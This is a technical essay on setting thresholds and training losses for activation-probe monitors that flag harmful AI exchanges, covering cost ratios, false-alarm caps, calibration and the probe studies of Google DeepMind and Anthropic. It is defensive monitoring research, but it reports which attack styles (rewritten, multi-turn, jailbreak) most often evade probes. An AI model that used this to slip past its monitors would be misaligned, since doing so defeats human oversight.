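Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the monitor has observed about it. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

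p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation of the threshold. If R is the cost ratio c_FN/c_FP, the monitor should flag an exchange when its probability of being harmful exceeds 1/(1 + R). With equal costs, that means flagging anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so the monitor should flag even an exchange that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. Elkan similarly notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

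The costs need not be in money, but they need a common baseline, and the simplest way to give them one is to define each cost as the difference between flagging and not flagging. For a harmless exchange, c_FP is how much worse things are if the monitor flags it. For a harmful one, c_FN is how much worse things are if the monitor doesn't. A correct flag may still take a reviewer's time, which lowers c_FN slightly. More importantly, c_FN counts only the harm that a flag would have prevented. If half of blocked attackers would get the same help elsewhere, c_FN is about half of what it would be if blocking always worked.

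Costs can also differ between exchanges. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20 if legitimate. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if fraudulent and earns 2% of x if legitimate. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. By the same logic, a monitor that covers both nerve agents and phishing emails should have a lower threshold for nerve agents.

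*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) puts a price on each type of error for a monitor that reads a feature of a language model's activations to catch mistakes in drafts before they reach customers. It assumes that a missed mistake costs $50 and a senior agent's needless review of a correct draft costs $0.42, a ratio of 119. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.8%. At the assumed mistake rate of 2%, reviewing every draft would cost about $420 per 1,000 drafts, compared with $1,000 for reviewing none. The best monitor setting brought the cost down to $8.96.

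Harmful exchanges are much rarer than mistakes in that example. If 0.01% of exchanges are harmful, flagging everything is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is at least as bad as about 10,000 false alarms.

The rule needs an actual probability, which a probe's score may not be. One common reason is that the training data contained far more harmful exchanges than real traffic does. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). If a share b of the training data was harmful, then

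odds in traffic = probe's odds × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − b)/b].

Suppose that a probe trained on a balanced set gives an exchange a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If the prevalence of harmful exchanges is actually 0.01%, the chance is about 0.09%. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor should flag exchanges that the probe scores above about 0.91. This correction assumes that the probe's probabilities were accurate on the training population and that only the proportions of harmful and harmless exchanges have changed.

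### The cost ratio behind a cap

The odds that an exchange is harmful equal the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) multiplied by the prior odds π/(1 − π). The cost rule can therefore also say to flag an exchange when

f₁(x)/f₀(x) > c_FP(1 − π) / (c_FN π).

This has the same form as the Neyman–Pearson rule, except that the costs and prevalence, rather than a cap, set the constant on the right. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, note that when the operator knows the distributions, the two approaches correspond one to one, so each cap has a matching cost ratio.

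In the earlier example, harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(3,1). If the prevalence is 0.01% and false alarms are capped at 0.1%, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is 118, and the implied cost ratio is 9,999/118, or about 85. Lowering the threshold slightly would produce about 85 more false alarms for each additional harmful exchange caught. An operator who considers the cap exactly right must therefore think that a miss is about as bad as 85 false alarms.

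| Cap on FPR | False alarms judged as bad as one miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6,500 |
| 1% | 840 |
| 0.1% | 85 |
| 0.05% | 46 |
| 0.01% | 13 |

The last row would be hard to defend for a monitor meant to prevent mass-casualty weapons, unless very few of the exchanges the monitor counts as harmful would ever contribute to an attack. Starting from the cost ratio gives the following thresholds for the same probe.

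| Cost ratio | Flag if the chance of harm exceeds | FPR | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.007% | 79% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.12% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 23% | 1.2% |

At a ratio of 1,000, the best threshold produces about 11,700 false alarms and 23 misses per million exchanges, which together are as bad as 34,900 false alarms. Keeping the 0.1% cap would produce only 1,000 false alarms but 54 misses, for a total of about 54,600, compared with 100,000 with no monitor.

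The implied ratio depends on the probe and the traffic as well as the cap. If a better probe had harmful scores centred on 4, the same 0.1% cap would imply a ratio of about 130. If harmful exchanges were ten times rarer, the original probe's implied ratio would be about 850.

Operators who don't know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm sometimes use a default. Feng and colleagues mention one convention, setting the cost ratio equal to the ratio of the class sizes. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that makes a miss as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The likelihood-ratio threshold becomes 1, and the monitor in the example flags 6.7% of harmless exchanges. The convention gives the two error rates equal weight, however rare harm is.

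Practitioners also commonly try many cost ratios and keep one whose observed error rate is just under a desired cap. Li and colleagues tested this with a 10% cap, using four classification methods on three kinds of simulated data. The observed error rate was nearly always within the cap, but in nine of the twelve combinations the true rate exceeded it in about 20% to 83% of repetitions. Matching a cap on a sample has the same problem, and introducing costs doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the true error rate for each cost and using those bounds to choose the cost.

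### The weights in Google DeepMind's probe study

In Google DeepMind's probe study, Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. They gave a weight of 5 to misses, 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. These weights apply to error rates rather than individual errors, so the 50-to-5 ratio doesn't mean that one false alarm on ordinary traffic counts as ten times worse than one miss.

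But the weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. In a million exchanges at a prevalence of 0.01%, one percentage point of the miss rate is one exchange, while one percentage point of the FPR is about 10,000. The formula therefore gives one miss a weight of 5 and each false alarm a weight of about 0.005 (50/10,000), so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, give the general conversion, in which the cost of one error is the weight on its rate divided by that class's share of the population. For a monitor, this means

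c_FN/c_FP = (weight on FNR / weight on FPR) × (1 − π)/π.

Kramár and colleagues give no figure for prevalence, so the 0.01% is an assumption. They explain the weights by saying that attacks are very rare and that the monitor should almost never flag ordinary requests. The implied cost ratio is inversely proportional to the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Cost ratio with miss weight 5 | Cost ratio with miss weight 1 |
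|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The weight on hard negatives needs the same care. Kramár and colleagues consider an occasional false alarm on hard negatives acceptable, and giving them a weight of 2, compared with 50 for ordinary traffic, seems to reflect that. But if hard negatives make up 1% of harmless traffic, each false alarm on one counts about four times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary request. It counts for less only if hard negatives make up more than about 4% of harmless traffic. This weight probably had no effect on the thresholds, because the study lists only ordinary traffic and short attacks as data for choosing them, but it did affect the comparison between classifiers on the test data.

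The researchers first weighted misses at 1, then raised the weight to 5 because the lower weight led to what they considered extremely high miss rates. The probe they selected for further work performed as follows under each weighting.

| Test data | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary traffic, short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary traffic, very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
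| Hard negatives, single prompts | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Hard negatives, conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| *Misses* | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Very long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Suppose a million exchanges include 100 short attacks. Raising the miss weight from 1 to 5 would reduce missed attacks from about 17 to 9 and increase false alarms from about 2,100 to 7,000, or about 600 more false alarms for each additional attack caught. The higher weight is better for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than about 600 false alarms. That figure lies between the 200 and 1,000 implied by the two sets of weights, as it should if each setting is close to the best for its own weights.

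Changing the weights may have changed the probe as well as the threshold, because Kramár and colleagues also used the weighted error to choose which of a design's 100 training runs to keep. But the results on short prompts are consistent with a change of threshold alone. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variances, both pairs of error rates would correspond to class means about 3.8 standard deviations apart.

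The weights also affected which classifier ranked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as an external classifier, had the lowest weighted test error of 16 classifiers when misses had a weight of 5. With a weight of 1, it came eighth out of 15, behind the selected probe. Its error rates were the same in both comparisons because it gives a yes-or-no answer and has no threshold to adjust, whereas the probes' thresholds could be adjusted to suit the new weights.

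The same weights can have different effects in different formulas. When Kramár and colleagues searched automatically for new probe designs, they gave ordinary false alarms a weight of 200 and misses a weight of 4, and scored each design by its largest weighted error instead of the average. If those were the only two errors, this scoring would lead to a point where the miss rate was 50 times the FPR. Minimising an average with the same weights would instead lead to a point where one more percentage point of false alarms caught 50 more percentage points of attacks.

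### Uncertain costs and prevalence

Operators rarely know the cost ratio to within a factor of ten, and they may not know the prevalence any better. The threshold depends almost entirely on the product of the two, R × π, so overestimating prevalence tenfold has nearly the same effect as overestimating the cost ratio tenfold.

Prevalence is hard to estimate because the operator rarely sees the harmful exchanges that the monitor misses. In principle, the operator could calculate it from the flag rate and the two error rates, but when harm is rare, a tiny error in the assumed FPR greatly distorts the estimate. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.01%, the monitor's FPR is 0.1%, and it detects 90% of harmful exchanges. If the operator believes the FPR is 0.09%, the estimated prevalence will be 0.021%, more than twice the true value.

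The sensitivity analysis in the table shows how much such mistakes matter. It uses the same two-normal example with a prevalence of 0.01% and gives the total cost per million exchanges, measured in false alarms, when the operator sets the threshold for one cost ratio but the true ratio is different.

| True cost ratio | Threshold set for 100 | Threshold set for 1,000 | Threshold set for 10,000 | No monitor |
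|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,300 | 14,000 | 67,500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 52,600 | 34,900 | 73,500 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 515,000 | 244,000 | 134,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, a threshold set for 1,000 is worse than having no monitor. Still, that threshold is the safest of the three for an operator who doesn't know which row is right, because its figure is never much more than twice the lowest in the row. The figure for the 100 threshold can be almost four times the lowest, and the figure for the 10,000 threshold can be more than ten times the lowest.

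An operator who can assign probabilities to the rows should instead use the average value of c_FN, because expected cost depends only on that average. If ratios of 100 and 10,000 are equally likely, the operator should set the threshold for a ratio of 5,050. That threshold flags about 4% of harmless exchanges, compared with 1.2% for a ratio of 1,000. A small chance that c_FN is extremely high can dominate the average, so the choice of threshold may depend largely on how seriously the operator takes catastrophic misuse.

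In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett use ranges of costs to decide which classifiers are worth keeping. On an ROC graph, all points with the same expected cost lie on a line with slope c_FP(1 − π)/(c_FN π), so a range of costs gives a range of slopes. In one of their examples, harmless cases outnumber positive ones by five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope is then between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout that range, so only its threshold needs adjusting. When the slope ranges from 0.5 to 3, three classifiers are each best for part of the range. Some classifiers are never best at any slope, so an operator can discard them without knowing the exact costs.

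Another option is to average a classifier's expected cost over a plausible range of cost ratios. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) develops scores that do this and applies them to a drug for preventing breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about whether patients should take it once their risk passes 1.66%, 2% or 3%. By the cost rule, these thresholds imply that failing to treat one real case is as bad as about 59, 49 or 32 unnecessary treatments, respectively.

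Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had adapted to a 2% threshold. That model did worst on a standard score that averages over every possible cost ratio, but best at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Similarly, an operator who believes a miss is as bad as 100 to 10,000 false alarms should judge a probe at harm probabilities from about 1% down to 0.01%, where how well it separates exchanges near 50% is almost irrelevant.

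### When a cap is easier to defend

Some costs, such as a reviewer's wages, are easy to state. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives an example of costs that are not: the anxiety and pain caused by errors in medical screening. The cost of missing a request for help with weapons is even harder to estimate, because the harm is rare, may come years later, and depends on what else the attacker can do.

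When nobody can justify a cost figure, stating one may add little except false precision. Kramár and colleagues chose their final weights by looking at the error rates that earlier weights produced, so the weights probably reflect which error rates they found acceptable more than the cost of a cyberattack. An operator who works this way might as well publish the acceptable false-positive rate, which outsiders can understand and check. But a hard cap on that rate can make it awkward to compare probes during development. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used a measure with hard cutoffs for false-positive rates but found its sudden jumps too confusing.

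An error budget can also cap the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses this measure. The cost rule limits the probability of harm in each exchange it lets through, whereas a cap on the false omission rate limits only the average across those exchanges. The cap has to be very low when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a monitor that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 0.01%, well within a budget of 0.1%.

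An operator who chooses a cap should still check the cost ratio it implies, which doesn't require a formula for the score distributions. The operator can lower the threshold slightly, count the additional false alarms on a sample of harmless traffic and the additional detections on a set of known attacks, and scale each count to its share of real traffic. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of additional false alarms for each additional harmful exchange caught. People who couldn't name a cost ratio in advance may have a clear opinion on whether 85 is too few or 6,500 too many.

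This check matters most when an operator uses the same cap for several products. In the two-normal example, a 0.1% cap implies a ratio of about 85 when one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. If the operator applied the same cap to a specialised product where one exchange in 100 was harmful, the implied ratio would be about 0.84, so the operator would be treating a miss as less serious than a false alarm. Keeping the ratio at 85 would mean flagging about 6% of that product's harmless exchanges.

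## Training the probe for unequal costs: surrogate losses and calibration

Caps and cost ratios change only the threshold, not the probe's scores. A developer can also build unequal costs into the probe's training. Whether this catches more harmful exchanges than moving the threshold depends on the training loss and how flexible the probe is.

### Why training doesn't minimise errors directly

It is hard to train a probe by directly minimising its number of errors, or their total cost, because both change only when an exchange's score crosses the threshold. A tiny change to one of the probe's weights usually changes no verdicts, so neither measure can show which way to adjust the weight. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimising the number of errors is computationally intractable for many useful families of classifiers.

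Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a function that changes gradually with the score. The usual choice for probes is cross-entropy, also called logistic loss. If z is the score before the logistic function σ, an exchange adds

L₁(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) if it is harmful, and

L₋₁(z) = log(1 + e^z) if it is harmless,

using natural logarithms. A harmful exchange adds 4.02 when its score is −4, 0.69 when its score is 0 and 0.02 when its score is 4. Both curves are convex, meaning that they never bend downwards, so training a linear probe on them cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally the best.

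Minimising a substitute raises the question of whether the resulting verdicts are the ones the operator wanted.

### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings here. Probability calibration is a property of a trained probe on a particular population. The probe has it if, for example, 90% of the exchanges that it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Classification calibration is a property of a loss. A loss has it if the score that minimises the expected loss is always on the correct side of the threshold. (Engineers also speak of calibrating a threshold to a 0.1% refusal rate, which just means setting it there.)

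A loss can be classification-calibrated without producing probabilities. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − z) for a harmful exchange with score z and max(0, 1 + z) for a harmless one. The score that minimizes the expected loss is 1 when harm is more likely than not and −1 when it is less likely. These scores give the right verdicts when the two errors cost the same, but they don't distinguish a 51% chance of harm from a 99% chance.

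Cross-entropy distinguishes exchanges that have different probabilities of being harmful. If an exchange has probability p of being harmful, the score with the lowest expected loss is the log odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), so σ(z) = p. A loss is called proper if predicting the true probability minimizes its expected value. Reid and Williamson (2010) work out how proper losses relate to classification-calibrated ones in *Composite Binary Losses*.

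When both kinds of error cost the same, Bartlett and colleagues give a simple test for calibration. Suppose that a harmful exchange with score z adds φ(z) to the training loss and a harmless one adds φ(−z), where φ is convex. The loss is classification-calibrated if and only if φ is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. Both cross-entropy and the hinge loss pass. A loss can fail even if it always falls as the score improves. One of their examples equals e^(−2z) below zero and e^(−z) above it, and it fails because it has a kink at zero. For any probability of harm between one third and two thirds, the best score under this loss is exactly zero, so the score doesn't indicate whether to flag the exchange.

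### Scott's condition for unequal costs

Flagging is the better choice when the probability of harm is above a threshold c. For a cost ratio of R, c = 1/(1 + R), which is about 0.1% when R is 1,000. A suitable loss should train the probe to give positive scores to exchanges whose probability of harm is above c and negative scores to the rest.

Scott (2012), in *Calibrated asymmetric surrogate losses*, gives the condition for this. If L₁ and L₋₁ are convex and differentiable at zero, L₁ must be falling there, L₋₁ must be rising, and their slopes must satisfy

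c·L₁′(0) + (1 − c)·L₋₁′(0) = 0.

To see why, take an exchange with a probability p of being harmful. Its expected loss at score z is pL₁(z) + (1 − p)L₋₁(z), and the slope of this expected loss at zero is

pL₁′(0) + (1 − p)L₋₁′(0).

The slope is positive when p is 0, negative when p is 1, and falls in a straight line between them. The condition makes it cross zero exactly at p = c. If p is above c, the slope is negative, so raising the score above zero reduces the expected loss. If p is below c, the slope is positive, so lowering the score below zero reduces it. Because the loss is convex, its minimum lies in the same direction as the reduction.

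Ordinary cross-entropy has slopes of −1/2 and 1/2 at zero, so the left side of the condition is (1 − 2c)/2, which is zero only when the costs are equal (c = 1/2). A developer who trained on ordinary cross-entropy and flagged every score above zero would require a 50% chance of harm, even if the costs called for a threshold of 0.1%.

Weighting the loss fixes this. Multiply L₁ by 1 − c and L₋₁ by c, so that each harmful example counts R times as much as a harmless one. The slopes become −(1 − c)/2 and c/2, and

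c × [−(1 − c)/2] + (1 − c) × c/2 = 0,

as required. But σ(z) no longer equals the probability of harm. With a cost ratio of 1,000, a score of zero gives σ(z) = 0.5 although the actual probability is about 0.1%.

The condition leaves some freedom in the shape of the loss. Scott studies "uneven margin" losses, which replace the harmless term φ(−z) with βφ(−γz). Here γ controls how quickly the penalty grows for harmless examples with high scores, and some researchers have found that adjusting it improves results when one class is much larger than the other. For a convex φ, the weighted loss remains calibrated for c only if β = 1/γ, since this keeps the slope at zero unchanged. Tuning β and γ separately usually trains the classifier for a different cost ratio from the intended one. Tuning the class weights so that the classifier performs well despite scarce harmful examples can cause the same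 problem, because those weights need not match the costs.

### What excess-risk bounds add

Classification calibration guarantees the right verdicts at the exact minimum of the loss, but training only gets close to it. An excess-risk bound limits how far the error rate can be from the best possible when the loss is slightly too high. Bartlett and colleagues prove bounds of the form

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss,

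where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value and ψ is a function that depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is never larger than the excess loss. For cross-entropy, ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, so the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. If training gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible cross-entropy, the error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing one percentage point requires an excess loss of no more than 0.00005. The bounds improve when few exchanges have a probability of harm close to 50%.

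Scott extends these bounds to unequal costs and shows that a useful bound exists exactly when the loss is calibrated for c. If it isn't, the loss could approach its minimum while the cost of the probe's errors stayed well above the lowest possible.

Such guarantees are weak when harm is rare, because even a monitor that never flagged anything would make few errors in total. The bounds are a good reason to reject an unsuitable loss, but they don't show that a probe detects much of the harmful content.

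### When moving the threshold is enough

For cross-entropy, weighting harmful examples by R changes the best score from log(p/(1 − p)) to

log(p/(1 − p)) + log R.

Training with the weights raises every score by the same amount, 6.9 for a cost ratio of 1,000, so the ranking of the exchanges stays the same. If the probe can represent the true log odds and has enough training data, lowering the threshold of an unweighted probe from 0 to −6.9 would therefore give the same verdicts as retraining it with the weights. One probe can then serve products with different cost ratios. Moving the threshold does not replace retraining for the hinge loss, because its ideal scores show only whether the probability is above or below 50%.

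The developer must also correct for prevalence. In log odds, Elkan's correction becomes a simple shift, where b is again the harmful share of the training data:

z in traffic = z + log(π/(1 − π)) − log(b/(1 − b)).

With a balanced training set and a prevalence of 0.01%, the shift is about −9.2. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the monitor should flag scores above 9.2 − 6.9 = 2.3, which corresponds to the σ(z) of 0.91 in the earlier example.

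A developer who prefers to weight the loss has to make the same correction. The right weight for each class is its error cost times its share of traffic, divided by its share of the training data. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, 0.01% of traffic is harmful, and the training set is balanced. The weight is then 1,000 × 0.0001/0.5 = 0.2 for harmful examples and 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, for harmless ones, so the harmless examples should count ten times as much as the harmful ones.

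Ignoring prevalence can make a monitor flag far too many harmless exchanges. Suppose a developer trained a probe on a balanced set, weighted harmful examples 1,000 times as heavily, and flagged every exchange with a logit above zero. If the probe's input score followed N(0,1) for harmless exchanges and N(3,1) for harmful ones, the monitor would flag 79% of harmless exchanges. The best threshold for the same error costs, given the actual prevalence, would flag 1.2%.

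### When a linear probe needs retraining

A linear probe can draw only a flat boundary through the activations, and the best one may depend on the costs. Suppose a probe reads two independent features, and harmless exchanges follow N(0,1) on both. Harmful exchanges average 3 on both, but their standard deviation is 1 on the first feature and 3 on the second. The table compares the best linear probes for two different caps on false alarms.

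| Linear probe | Weight on first feature ÷ weight on second | Misses at 5% FPR | Misses at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a 5% cap | 4.7 | 5% | 56% |
| Best for a 0.01% cap | 1.3 | 10% | 40% |

Under the loose cap, most harmful exchanges score well above the threshold, and relying heavily on the second feature would push some of them below it because their values on that feature vary widely. Under the tight cap, the threshold is so high that it takes both features to raise the average harmful score above it. If the first probe's threshold were raised to meet the tight cap, it would miss 56% of harmful exchanges, compared with 40% for the probe designed for that cap.

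Retraining with different class weights can change how much a linear probe relies on each feature, which moving its threshold can't do. But retraining may not find the best linear probe for a given cap. The results of Bartlett and colleagues and of Scott assume that training can choose from all possible functions. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that this kind of guarantee gives no information about the restricted families of functions that developers normally use.

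H-consistency bounds are an attempt to fill this gap. H stands for the family of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear probes on one layer. The bounds have the form

excess error within H + M_error ≤ Γ(excess loss within H + M_loss),

where Γ is an increasing function and "within H" means compared with the best member of the family. Each M is a minimisability gap. For the loss, it is the difference between the lowest average loss that any member of H can achieve and the average that would result from choosing the best score for each exchange separately.

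If H contains every function, the gaps disappear and the bound reduces to an ordinary excess-risk bound, which is why *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) describes H-consistency as the stronger guarantee. If a linear probe can't represent the true log odds, M_loss remains positive even after perfect training. The bound then allows the trained probe to make more errors than the best linear probe.

The guarantees also depend on how the family of classifiers is restricted. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) calculates bounds for linear classifiers whose constant term b can't exceed a limit B in absolute value. For the hinge loss, the guarantee weakens in proportion as B falls below 1, so it is ten times weaker at B = 0.1. These bounds apply to the ordinary error rate, not weighted costs, but the constant term matters even more when costs are unequal, because a weighted cross-entropy probe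 has to absorb the whole log R shift in its constant. A training penalty that kept the constant small would therefore defeat the purpose of the weights.

Theory doesn't settle whether class weights will help a particular linear probe, but this is easy to test. The developer can train several versions with different weights, set each version's threshold to give the same FPR, and compare their misses.

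### Training under a cap

A developer can also cap the false-alarm rate directly in the training problem. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints*, Rigollet and Tong (2011) replace both error rates with convex surrogates. They then combine a given set of classifiers to minimise the surrogate miss rate while keeping the surrogate false-alarm rate below a fixed level. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting classifier meets the cap and has a surrogate miss rate close to the lowest available under it.

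The guarantee holds because the surrogate is never smaller than the error it replaces, so if its average over harmless exchanges is below 0.1%, the true FPR is too. But the surrogate can be much larger than the true rate, which makes the cap stricter than intended. One example is log₂(1 + e^z), a rescaled cross-entropy that equals 1 at the threshold, z = 0. If all harmless exchanges had the same score, that score would have to be below about −7.3 to keep the average under 0.1%, although any score below zero would produce no false alarms. Training could sacrifice a lot of detection to push harmless scores down that far.

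For this reason, it is often better to train the probe in the ordinary way and then use the umbrella algorithm, which counts actual false alarms on held-out exchanges. A constraint during training makes more sense when the probe is too simple to do well at every threshold, as in the two-feature example, because the constraint can influence which features the probe uses.

### Plain cross-entropy at Google DeepMind

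Kramár and colleagues train Google DeepMind's Gemini probes on unweighted cross-entropy, going through the whole training set 1,000 times. They account for unequal costs only after training, when they use weighted error rates to choose a threshold and to select the best of 100 training runs.

Using validation error to choose among training runs helped only a little. The selected run's weighted test error was lower than that of the run with the median validation error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3 across probe designs. Changing the probe design helped much more. Among the median runs, weighted test error was 6.4% for the linear probe that averages its token scores and 2.5% for the best design. The run that did best on the test data was often much better than the selected run, so better validation data might make selection more useful.

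The researchers choose the threshold by measured error rates, so the final score also doesn't need to be a probability. Their moving-average probe is trained on the mean of an exchange's token scores, but in use it takes the highest value of a running average. Cross-entropy training lets σ(z) be read as a probability only when z is that mean. The highest running average tends to be larger, especially in long prompts, so a threshold calculated from c would flag too much.

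### Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss

Anthropic changed the loss itself, mainly because its probe has to score a response while the model is still generating it. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe scores every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage, and only one later becomes harmful. With ordinary cross-entropy at every token, the shared passage is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so training pushes its score towards a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the probe to be able to give low scores until the harmful content appears.

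Their loss has two parts. The first is the smoothing described earlier, over a window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1))/M.

The second is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each position,

loss = Σ w_t × CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/λ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/λ),

where y is the exchange's label, CE is cross-entropy, and both sums run over all positions with a full window of M tokens. The weights add up to 1. This formula for turning scores into weights is a softmax, and λ is its temperature. A very small λ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, while a very large one weights all positions equally. Cunningham and colleagues use λ = 1.

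An exchange might have 100 positions with a smoothed score of −4 each, followed by 20 with a smoothed score of 3 each. Its loss depends on its label as follows.

| Label of the exchange | Plain average of cross-entropy | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.36 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.52 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful only in its last 20 positions, these scores are what an operator would want. The plain average still gives a large loss because it penalises the low scores on the harmless opening. The softmax weights give the opening less than 0.5% of the total weight, so the softmax-weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is entirely harmless, the high scores at the end would cause a false alarm. The plain average dilutes this mistake with 100 correct scores, while the softmax-weighted loss concentrates on it.

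The formula penalizes false alarms heavily because a single flag stops the rest of the response, not because of a judgement about costs. It contains no cost ratio, and harmful and harmless exchanges each get a total weight of 1. A developer who wanted to express a cost ratio in training would have to add class weights.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each part of the loss on a probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attempts had never been used in training, and set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting, less often against probes with one of the two, and least often against the probe with both. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

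The combined loss also beat two alternatives based on the highest probability so far in the exchange. The first trained on this running maximum, which matches how the monitor is used but can make training difficult because only the highest-scoring position affects each update. The second started with ordinary token probabilities and gradually moved to the running maximum.

The loss produced a probe that better separated attacks from ordinary conversations at the refusal rate Anthropic cared about. A more lenient threshold can't explain these gains, because all the probes had the same refusal rate on WildChat. The comparison doesn't show how the loss affects false alarms on more sensitive subjects, and all the attacks concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The measure may also understate successful attacks, since the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the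 probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the model had already produced some harmful text.

### Guarantees that don't cover Anthropic's loss

The results of Bartlett and colleagues and of Scott apply to a loss that depends on one score and one label. Anthropic's loss depends on all the scores in an exchange, and each position's weight depends on the others. Scott's slope condition also requires a convex loss, and this loss isn't convex because it can rise and then fall as a score decreases. For example, if a harmful exchange has only two positions and both have a smoothed score of 0, the loss is 0.69. Lowering one score to −1 raises the loss to 0.86, but lowering it further eventually brings the loss back towards 0.69, because that position loses its weight.

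Scott gives an example of how the slope condition can mislead when a loss isn't convex. An uneven margin loss based on a logistic curve, with γ = 2, is calibrated for a probability threshold of about 0.376, so it weights a miss roughly 1.7 times as heavily as a false alarm. Yet its slopes at zero are equal and opposite, which would suggest that it suits equal costs.

The theory doesn't cover Anthropic's probe for two further reasons. The probe is linear, so the guarantees about unrestricted functions wouldn't apply even with a simpler loss. The monitor also replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average after training, so its scores differ slightly from those that training optimised. None of this makes the loss a bad one, and the red-teaming results are better evidence of its value than a classification-calibration theorem would be. But the operator shouldn't read σ(z̄) as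 a probability or derive the threshold from a cost ratio alone, though the umbrella algorithm still applies.

The training labels are another reason for caution. In these experiments, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with scores from an external classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, although yes-or-no labels led to similar performance. A probe that reproduced those scores perfectly would match the classifier's estimate of harm, which could be too high or too low.

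### How well probe scores match real frequencies

Even probes trained on ordinary cross-entropy can be poorly calibrated on new data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on synthetic conversations and compared the scores with labels from GPT-4o on six other datasets. The scores mostly underestimated how likely a conversation was to be high-stakes. Calibration was especially poor for posts about mental health and for a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the poor result on the dialogues to the small sample, and think the probes had not properly learned what counts as high-stakes in the mental health posts. Most of the language-model classifiers they tested were also poorly calibrated.

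The researchers wanted their cascade to send a language model the conversations with the least certain probe classifications. With a well-calibrated probe and balanced data, those conversations would score close to 0.5. Because their probes were not well calibrated, the researchers chose the conversations closest to the median score instead.

If a probe's scores are too low by the same amount everywhere, the operator can estimate a constant from a modest number of labelled exchanges and add it to z. This won't work if the error varies between subjects, as it did across these datasets, because a constant that corrected the scores for medical conversations could make them worse for financial ones. The operator would also need the prevalence correction, since half of the test conversations were high-stakes.

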